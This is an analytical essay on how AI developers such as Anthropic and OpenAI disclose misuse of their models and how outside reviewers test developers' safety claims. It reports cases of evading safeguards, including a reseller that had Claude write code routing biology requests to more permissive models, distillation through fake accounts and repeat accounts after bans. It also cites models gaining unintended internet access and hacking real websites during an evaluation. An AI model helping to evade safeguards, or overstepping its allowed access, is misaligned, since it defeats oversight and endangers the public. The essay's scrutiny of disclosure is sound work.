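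Economists call this unravelling. It would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary, because every developer except the worst would disclose voluntarily, and readers would identify the worst by its silence. The argument requires that publishing costs nothing, that readers can trust what a developer publishes, that they know when it has something to publish, and that they draw the right conclusion when it doesn't publish. Threat reports don't meet the second condition, since outsiders can seldom verify their claims.

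In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that when readers don't know whether a company has anything to disclose, a company with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose that half of the developers in the example have never measured their score and can't prove that they haven't. Out of every ten developers, five are silent because they have nothing to publish, and their average score is 3. If the developers that know they have a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, they add two more with an average of 1.5. Readers who work this out will assume that a silent developer has a score of about 2.6, so a developer with a 2 is better off saying nothing, while one with a 3 still gains by publishing. Even if only one developer in ten has never measured its score, readers will assume that a silent developer has about a 1.7, so a developer with a 1 still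 benefits from staying silent.

Misuse of AI fits Dye's assumption well. If a developer doesn't report a large theft in a given month, there may have been none, its monitoring may have missed one, or it may have found one and decided not to publish it. In January 2026 the public heard nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI about Mexico and had no way to tell which of these was true.

A company in Dye's model does nothing wrong by being uninformed, but a developer that doesn't know about misuse of its own model may have failed to look. If readers give silent developers the benefit of the doubt, a developer can protect its reputation by monitoring less, because it then has less to hide. Readers should therefore judge silence somewhat more harshly than the example suggests, especially when a company has millions of users and publishes no misuse cases.

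Readers may also be too trusting even when they know a company is hiding something. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). They paired participants over repeated rounds and gave one member of each pair, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show the number to the receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed it.

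Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. A guess of 5 earned the sender 110 points, a guess of 2 earned 17, and a guess of 1 lost the sender 29. A sender with a 1 gained 46 points if the receiver guessed 2 instead of 1. Receivers knew that the sender always had a number, so the uncertainty in Dye's model could not explain any silence. Under unravelling, receivers should have treated silence as a sign of a 1, and senders should have revealed every higher number.

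In practice, senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw no number and guessed too high, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice. Senders seem to have understood this, because their stated expectations of what receivers would guess were accurate on average. When the researchers told participants the true number after each round, receivers became more sceptical and senders disclosed more.

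Readers of threat reports rarely get that kind of feedback, because they can learn what a developer left out only if an attacker exposes records, an employee talks to a journalist or a victim comes forward. Judging a company is very different from playing a laboratory game for points, and professional security researchers are probably more sceptical than the participants were. But most people learn about these cases from news stories, which cover what the developer published.

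### What a developer gains by publishing misuse

In these models, publishing a good score helps a company and publishing a bad one hurts it. Publishing a misuse case can do both, because it shows that criminals found the product useful and that the company caught them. A company may therefore want to publish a case even when the events are alarming.

Some cases make a developer look vigilant. Anthropic says in the introduction to its September report that it disrupted the activity in every case and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A case the company caught early fits that claim much better than one it learned about after the data had been taken.

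Other cases can serve as advertising for the model. Anthropic writes that Iranian propaganda organisations used Claude to produce plans and manuals that would otherwise have needed "a fully staffed program office". Anthropic meant this as a warning, but a business choosing a model could see it as a reason to buy Claude.

A case can also support a commercial or political position. After describing criminals who pose as cheap resellers of Claude and steal their customers' credentials, Anthropic advises organisations to buy AI access only through authorised channels. That is sound security advice, and it also protects Anthropic's sales. The company argues in its section on biology that AI providers will see threats that even governments can't. This may well be true, but it also supports giving AI companies a larger role in security.

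These interests help predict which cases a developer will choose, though they don't show that any case is false. In both GTG-1002 and the Mexican theft, Claude did most of the hands-on work and the attackers targeted government agencies. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 itself and devoted a whole report to it. Gambit publicised the Mexican theft, and Anthropic left it out of the cyber section of its next report. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a company that wanted to advertise its vigilance would make the same choices.

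### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's interest is clearest where it accuses its competitors. In September it said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers, which had used fake accounts to get around its ban on customers in China and copy Claude's abilities through distillation. It says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and used the results to train its Qwen models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the exchanges for training. It also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company, but it gives no totals for either. For the other five, Anthropic published the totals below, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

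| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | At least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | At least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

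The totals are hard to compare because they cover very different periods. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times higher. Not every exchange is a separate piece of copied ability, either. In one ten-day stretch, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It is also difficult to attribute exchanges to a particular company. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and it doesn't explain how it divided shared traffic between companies.

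The accusations damage companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and they strengthen the argument for restricting Chinese access to American models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model and gave up because of the safeguards. It says Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This story advertises Fable and criticises a competitor, though it also reflects badly on Opus 4.6. Anthropic also concedes that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded, and that Alibaba quickly moved to other accounts after a ban.

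The Next Web reports that Beijing rejected similar claims in a US intelligence advisory naming six Chinese firms, but the article includes no reply from the companies that Anthropic accused. A government's general denial is little help in checking Anthropic's counts. The companies' own records could help, but publishing them would also reveal how the companies train their models.

The copying cases also show how much discretion a developer has over what it discloses from private conversations. Anthropic describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance footage to have one person's behaviour analysed, and an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company whose requests exposed live passwords. Both thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model and did not know that Anthropic could see what they wrote. Anthropic names neither person, and the surveillance may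 well be of public interest. Even so, a company that withholds another case on grounds of confidentiality is making its own judgement about what should stay private.

### Legitimate reasons for silence

Many omissions have good explanations. Gambit had commercial reasons to publish quickly, but it held back technical details for more than six weeks to give the Mexican agencies time to respond. Police may ask a developer not to alert a suspect. Anthropic describes only a small sample of the techniques that Chinese developers used to extract Claude's reasoning, and a full list could help others do the same. In cases like Tumbler Ridge, the user's privacy would rule out publication even if nobody had made a mistake.

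These reasons make silence harder to interpret. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if publishing is costly, because companies with moderately good news also stay silent. Readers then can't tell them apart from companies with something to hide. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can cite the same victims and investigations as one that is protecting them, and outsiders can seldom tell the difference. The reasons apply much less to totals, because saying how many serious cases a company withheld would not usually identify a victim or teach anyone to commit a crime.

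### When the most candid developer looks worst

Publishing more cases can make a developer look less safe than its competitors. Suppose one company has 100 serious misuse operations on its platform in a year, detects 60 and publishes 30. Another has 300, detects 20 and publishes none. A reader who counts published cases will see 30 at the first company and none at the second, although the second had three times as much misuse and detected far less of it. If the first company improves its detection, it will have more cases to publish and could look even worse.

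News coverage adds to the effect. The attacker in Mexico used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Bloomberg's headline named only Claude. Anthropic's September report led to headlines about Claude being misused for surveillance and weapons, while xAI had published no misuse cases that could lead to similar stories. Drug companies could benefit similarly from not publishing unfavourable trials.

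Much of the criticism of OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting concerned its decision not to call the police. OpenAI faced that decision only because its systems had flagged the shooter's account. A developer without such monitoring would have protected the public less, but it would have known nothing about the shooter and had no internal debate for a newspaper to report.

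## Do banned accounts and rising counts show that harm was prevented?

When a developer writes that it "disrupted" misuse, it may mean that it closed an account, that it made the people behind an operation stop or slow down, or that it prevented a loss that would otherwise have happened. The developer's own records can prove that it closed an account, but a ban doesn't prove the other two. In several of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, little happened beyond the account closure.

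### What a ban interrupts

In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines an operation as disrupted if "we banned every account we could link to the actor", and says this shut the whole operation down. That would be true only if Anthropic had found all of the actor's accounts and the people using them couldn't continue without Claude.

One of the weapons cases shows why banning accounts may not prevent harm. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it has evidence that the group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that doesn't rely on Claude. Losing Claude may well have slowed the work, but the group still had its rockets and presumably the code that Claude had written.

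The Malian surveillance case appears under the heading "Disrupting a national mass interception and surveillance platform", but the ban left the platform running. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of Mali's mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number without a court order, because the consultant who built it had that check removed. The ban brought no immediate benefit to the people under surveillance, though it might still matter if the platform needs repairs and the consultant can't find another model to help.

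The platform behind the chikungunya request resold access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every associated account and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic. The operator was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers were still reaching Claude through services that don't retain what users write.

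The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. A change like this could look like success to Anthropic, because it would receive fewer dangerous requests. But the research continued, with some help from a model whose developer may not have been looking for misuse.

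People also return after bans in simpler ways. OpenAI found that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news operation had already used 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects them to try again.

Anthropic comes closest to claiming that it averted harm in its account of LKM, a French advertising agency that it says ran about 70 fake news sites. It says it disrupted the network early, before the sites could build an authentic audience, but by then they had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The network had probably been running for months, since LKM registered the domains in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. Anthropic also says that most of the influence content it found across all its cases drew little or no authentic engagement. If the LKM sites would have failed anyway, the ban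 averted very little harm.

Outsiders could at least test whether the ban interrupted LKM's work, because the sites and their matching X accounts are public. If posting stopped soon after the ban, LKM probably depended on Claude. If posting continued at the same pace, LKM had found a substitute. Anthropic lists a sample of the sites but doesn't say whether they stopped publishing.

### Dark Clark and the Breakout Scale

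OpenAI rates a Russian influence operation it calls "Dark Clark" as its most successful opponent so far. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned the accounts. The operators had run a front organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. It hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, says OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research.

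According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In one report, they claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny.

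OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, proposed the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | What has happened | Example | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic |
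| 2 | Content is on several platforms without spreading, or spreads on only one | LKM's fake news sites | Anthropic |
| 3 | Content spreads to new communities on several platforms | Bangladeshi fake news videos | Anthropic |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Articles by fake Iranian-run journalists | OpenAI |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark | OpenAI |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these cases | |

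A high rating is evidence that harm was not averted, because the content had already spread when OpenAI rated it. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above a low rating of 1 or 2, but that could mean either that OpenAI catches them early or that most of them are unpersuasive.

The scale also covers only what investigators can see in public. OpenAI placed an operation that used an outlet called Focus Lens News at the low end of Category 2, but said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's covert work, including its attempts to manipulate people directly. Even for public content, the scale measures reach and doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

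Investigators have some discretion in applying the categories. Anthropic found no evidence that either the LKM sites or the Bangladeshi videos had reached a wider audience, yet it gave LKM a 2 and the Bangladeshi operation a 3. Operators can also mislead investigators. In October 2024 OpenAI gave a 3 to an operation known as Stop News, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with websites in Britain. OpenAI (2025) reported that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers had shown that the partnerships were probably fictional. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, which relied on other people's examination of the public evidence.

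The same danger applies to Dark Clark, because its operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned readers about this and relied on press stories, fact-checks and official denials. These sources show that the false claims spread, but they are weaker evidence that Dark Clark was responsible for each claim.

The ban probably didn't interrupt much of the operation. The local researchers wrote most of the centre's material, and sending a fake email to schools doesn't require a chatbot. OpenAI says the operation closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Publishing the report may have disrupted the operation more than closing the accounts did, because the researchers could find out who was paying them and editors could refuse the centre's articles.

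The Iranian operation in the same report was also well under way. Antoniuk dates its nearly 100 articles from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of OpenAI's report. Either OpenAI didn't ban the accounts until that month, or the articles kept appearing after the ban.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's largest detailed sample covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the share of these accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from about 33.5% in the first half of that year to about 56.1% in the second.

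Anthropic's automated systems and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers kept the investigated and banned accounts that had enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of hacking techniques. They summarised each account and extracted 13,873 observations of techniques from the summaries. An account that Anthropic banned after two or three prompts would have left little to match, so the sample probably favours people who used Claude for longer or in more elaborate ways. The researchers don't report how many accounts they left out.

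Guru and colleagues then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Security specialists often multiply such factors, so that a zero on any of them makes the whole risk zero. The researchers chose addition because they wanted to flag cases with a component missing. A novice who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack tool still scores above zero despite having no malicious intent, as does a criminal who writes working malware but has no known victim. This is sensible for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but it also means, as the researchers acknowledge, that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An increase in high-scoring accounts therefore doesn't necessarily mean more victims.

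The rise is too large to be chance. If each half of the year contributed about 416 accounts, random variation would typically move the difference by three or four percentage points, and the actual difference is 22.6 points. But the rise could come from a change in which accounts Anthropic caught, or which ones the researchers included, rather than a change in misuse.

The size of change required is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of riskier accounts for each low-risk one:

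- In the first half, the odds were 33.5 ÷ 66.5, or about 0.50.
- In the second half, they were 56.1 ÷ 43.9, or about 1.28.
- The odds therefore rose by a factor of 1.28 ÷ 0.50, or about 2.5.

If riskier accounts became about 2.5 times more likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts, the whole rise would appear with no change in misuse. In the invented example below, the same 2,000 accounts misuse Claude in each half of the year.

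| | Medium risk or higher | Low risk | Share at medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts misusing Claude, in either half | 670 | 1,330 | 33.5% |
| Caught and included, first half | 134 (20%) | 266 (20%) | 33.5% |
| Caught and included, second half | 340 (51%) | 266 (20%) | 56.1% |

An account had to pass more than one stage to enter the study, so smaller changes at each stage could together produce a factor of 2.5, which is large for a single improvement in detection. If riskier accounts became 1.6 times as likely to be caught, and those caught became 1.6 times as likely to leave enough detail to be included, the combined factor would be 2.56.

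There is reason to think detection changed. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, near the middle of the study, and said in its November report that it had since improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. Such classifiers also contribute to the risk score, so a new version could give the same behaviour a different score.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed, but they argue that misuse changed too, because more users were asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Listing the user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing attack tools became 12% less common. But the first two would also have become more common in the sample if Anthropic got better at noticing people inside a victim's network.

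The changes in technique are also small compared with the change in risk. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network was the strongest marker of a risky account, but only 54 of the 832 accounts did it. Even if all 54 were in the second half, they would make up about 13% of it, too few to explain the whole rise of 22.6 points.

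Misuse may well have become more dangerous that year. Models improved, and the attacker who stole Mexican government data with Claude was working inside victims' networks during the second half of the study. The study can't show how much of the 22.6 points reflects such changes. If Anthropic still has records from the earlier months, running the later detection systems on them would help separate changes in misuse from changes in detection.

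Guru and colleagues also state that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. A rising percentage can't establish that, because the share of risky accounts can rise while their number falls. The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but a person who opens a new account after every ban could appear in the sample many times.

### Ban totals without a denominator

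Some developers also publish the total number of accounts they have banned, as Anthropic does for each half-year on its transparency pages. These totals avoid the problem of hand-picked cases and show that the company enforces its rules on some scale. If most of the bans were correct, they also give a minimum for the number of accounts that broke the rules.

Counts of banned accounts don't show whether misuse is getting better or worse. Suppose a developer's bans double in a year, from 100,000 to 200,000. If it caught a quarter of abusive accounts in both years, the number it missed also doubled, from 300,000 to 600,000. But if there were 400,000 abusive accounts in both years and it went from catching a quarter of them to catching half, the number it missed fell from 300,000 to 200,000. The developer would publish the same total in both cases, though the public is much safer in the second.

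Bans can also double because the company has twice as many customers, because banned users keep opening new accounts, or because a cruder filter removes innocent users. A policy change can have the same effect. Anthropic closed some of the accounts in its September report for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. Banning many such users would raise the total but provide no evidence about hacking or fraud.

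Dividing bans by active accounts shows how often the company bans its customers. To judge how well the company detects abuse, a reader would need the number of abusive accounts, including those it never found, and no company can simply look that up.

### Estimating the misuse that nobody caught

Ecologists face a similar problem when estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in a later catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, could give a rough estimate of unseen misuse if two detectors search the same activity independently.

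Suppose an automated filter finds 60 operations, and investigators who can't see its results find 40. Twelve operations are on both lists.

1. The investigators found 12 of the filter's 60 operations, which is 20%.
2. If the filter's finds are typical, the investigators also found about 20% of all operations.
3. Their 40 operations are therefore about a fifth of the total, which must be about 200.

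The general formula estimates the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, which gives 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 operations. The two lists together contain 88 different operations, so about 112 are on neither list.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. It would have been 300 with eight shared operations and 150 with sixteen. The method also assumes that all operations are about equally easy to find, but both detectors will tend to catch the careless ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Even so, the public would learn far more from a range of 150 to 300 than from a list of 88 cases.

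The method fails when developers share tips, because an operation can then appear on both lists without both developers having found it themselves. Suppose the counts of 60 and 40 came from two developers looking for operations that used both companies' models. The first tells the second about 24 operations it had missed, and the second confirms them all. The second developer's list grows to 64 and the overlap to 36, so the formula gives 60 × 64 ÷ 36, or about 107. The estimate of unseen operations falls from 112 to 19, although neither developer has discovered any new operations.

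Developers regularly share tips. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan case, and Microsoft worked with both companies on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. A seemingly more useful overlap appears in an October 2025 report, where OpenAI links an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection after reading Anthropic's report, so the two companies may have found the actor separately, unless OpenAI's earlier publication had helped Anthropic.

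Sharing tips protects people, so developers shouldn't stop doing it to get better statistics. They could keep the numbers usable by recording what each had found before receiving the other's tips. They would also have to agree on when two sets of accounts count as one operation.

Capture-recapture can't estimate misuse that neither detector had any chance of seeing. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and what they do with it never enters a developer's logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an analysis of where evidence about AI-assisted hacking comes from, predicts that attackers will move to such models if they become about as cost-effective as the commercial ones, if commercial safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Attackers can also split their work between several providers, so that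 each provider sees only part of it.

Some of the people in Anthropic's report were already using models they hosted themselves. A researcher linked to the Chinese military ran one alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan. Mali's platform runs entirely on local models. If more users switch to self-hosted models, a developer's ban totals will fall and its record will seem to improve, while the misuse continues on computers it can't monitor.

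## What happens when outsiders review a developer's claims about its own safety?

A developer can open a safety result to outsiders more easily than a misuse case, because a test seldom involves a victim, a suspect or a police investigation. METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do without human help, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably right about the risk but had not provided enough evidence to establish this.

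In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic worries that a model able to do all the work of AI researchers could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or leave people unable to control the technology. It rated the current risk of such a catastrophe "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to replacing its researchers.

Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set, it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

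### The staff survey

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could. Staff said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities.

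Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also had material from an earlier review, including five redacted passages and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

The answer options were a serious problem. The lowest probability participants could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. All 16 could have chosen that answer while thinking the odds were nearly even, which is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

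Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that anyone had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have corrected a respondent who misread the question and wrongly ticked "unlikely".

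One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. The missing answer hardly changes the risk, but "none of the participants" was a stronger claim than Anthropic's records supported.

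The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. They read in the opening line that their answers would help rule a stricter set of safeguards in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this and the small sample minor issues.

It was more concerned about whether people can judge such things at all. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic's participants estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30% to 700%, a range so wide that they may not all have been estimating the same thing.

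Most of these weaknesses were invisible to the public, as the table shows.

| Weakness in the survey | Could readers see it in Anthropic's public documents? |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part | Yes |
| Five first gave answers implying more risk | Yes, in the system card, but not in the risk report |
| One of the five never answered directly | No |
| The lowest available answer covered everything below 50% | Partly: the 50% threshold was public |
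| The wording leaned towards ruling the ability out | No |
| The question assumed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding | No: the risk report left out "modest" |

### Agreement without adequate evidence

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

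METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a whole field of research. The private material from Anthropic also helped, but was not enough by itself. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original risk report.

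Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but that is little reason to trust its method for a stronger model. Much of the outside evidence did not exist in February, when Anthropic made the claim, and the same survey could produce the same reassuring answer when the danger was real. METR's review explicitly doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR finished.

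METR wrote two versions of the review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would explain the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it removed one minor issue and its only significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR recommends the original. Having both versions lets readers see what needed correcting and is fair to Anthropic, which gets credit for its corrections.

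Anthropic could have prevented them from seeing either version. Under the agreement, it could redact sensitive information, which it didn't do, and it could veto publication. But it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders would have known about the unpublished review and could have drawn their own conclusions. Disclosing that a review is under way removes the uncertainty that protects silent companies in Dye's model. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

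### A conclusion that METR upheld

METR has been more favourable about Anthropic's work on sabotage, the risk that a model will undermine the organisation using it. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4, and agreed that the risk was very low, though it disputed some of the reasoning. It then examined an unredacted version of the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, and suggested where more analysis would help. METR again published two versions of the review, one reflecting changes it expected Anthropic to make.

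In October 2025, METR said it had often had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. So when METR upholds a claim, this shows that the argument survives expert criticism if the company's facts are right, but it is weaker evidence that the facts are right. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

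Redactions are another problem, because readers can't know whether the missing text would have changed the reviewer's mind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It states that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR has less reason than the developers to hide information that would embarrass the developers.

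### Biological risk with and without private data

Biological claims are harder to review in public because a full account of the tests could help someone develop a weapon. SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tests OpenAI's models, reviewed the biological claims in a recent Anthropic risk report. SecureBio had the non-public data behind Anthropic's judgement and could ask follow-up questions. In September 2026, a different group assessed Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos 5.1 with only public evidence.

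Anthropic already assumed that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, and the reviewers agreed that this was likely.

The reviewers were less happy with the evidence. Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of specialists who had tried working with the model. There may have been fewer than ten of these specialists, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

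The reviewers also questioned a test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two or three hours on it, and allowed the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced those tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources, but their own prices imply six to 15 times. Either way, the model might have scored higher with more resources.

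The reviewers had enough public evidence to raise a good question about the test, but they couldn't find out whether more computing power would have changed the model's score without Anthropic's cooperation. They could only recommend that Anthropic give the model more computing power or publish how its score changed with the amount. A reviewer with SecureBio's access could have asked for those results, just as METR asked about the five survey participants.

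The definition of the threshold matters as much as the test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company has revised it many times, and in May 2026 it changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Some might well have met the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it makes "below the threshold" a weaker reassurance, much as a drug trial's result means less if the researchers changed the outcome they were measuring.

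Access can also bring a reviewer closer to the company. Anthropic names SecureBio among the experts it consulted while forming its view of the biological threat in the February risk report. SecureBio may have improved that analysis, but an organisation that helped frame a threat is less likely to say the framing is wrong.

SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses when they do, and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot make it remove unfavourable findings. These rules work only with developers that accept them. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-5.5, so the rules are compatible with OpenAI's approval requirement, at least when OpenAI is willing.

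### A gap that Anthropic found itself

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure that had undermined its February risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have revealed the problem.

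Anthropic used another Claude model to search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors who were testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", partly because one unnoticed gap made it more likely that there were others.

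A reviewer working from the February risk report would have had little chance of finding this gap in the filters, because Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms a source of risk when it wrote the report. Reviewers who rely on a developer's documents tend to miss the same risks the developer missed. To find the gap, someone would have had to test whether the filters were running everywhere, rather than examine an argument that assumed they were.

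Outsiders can still catch some problems by comparing a company's statements with each other. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) questioned Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. He pointed out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it searched its old records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

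Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has had the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web notes that the trust did not request a review of the August report.

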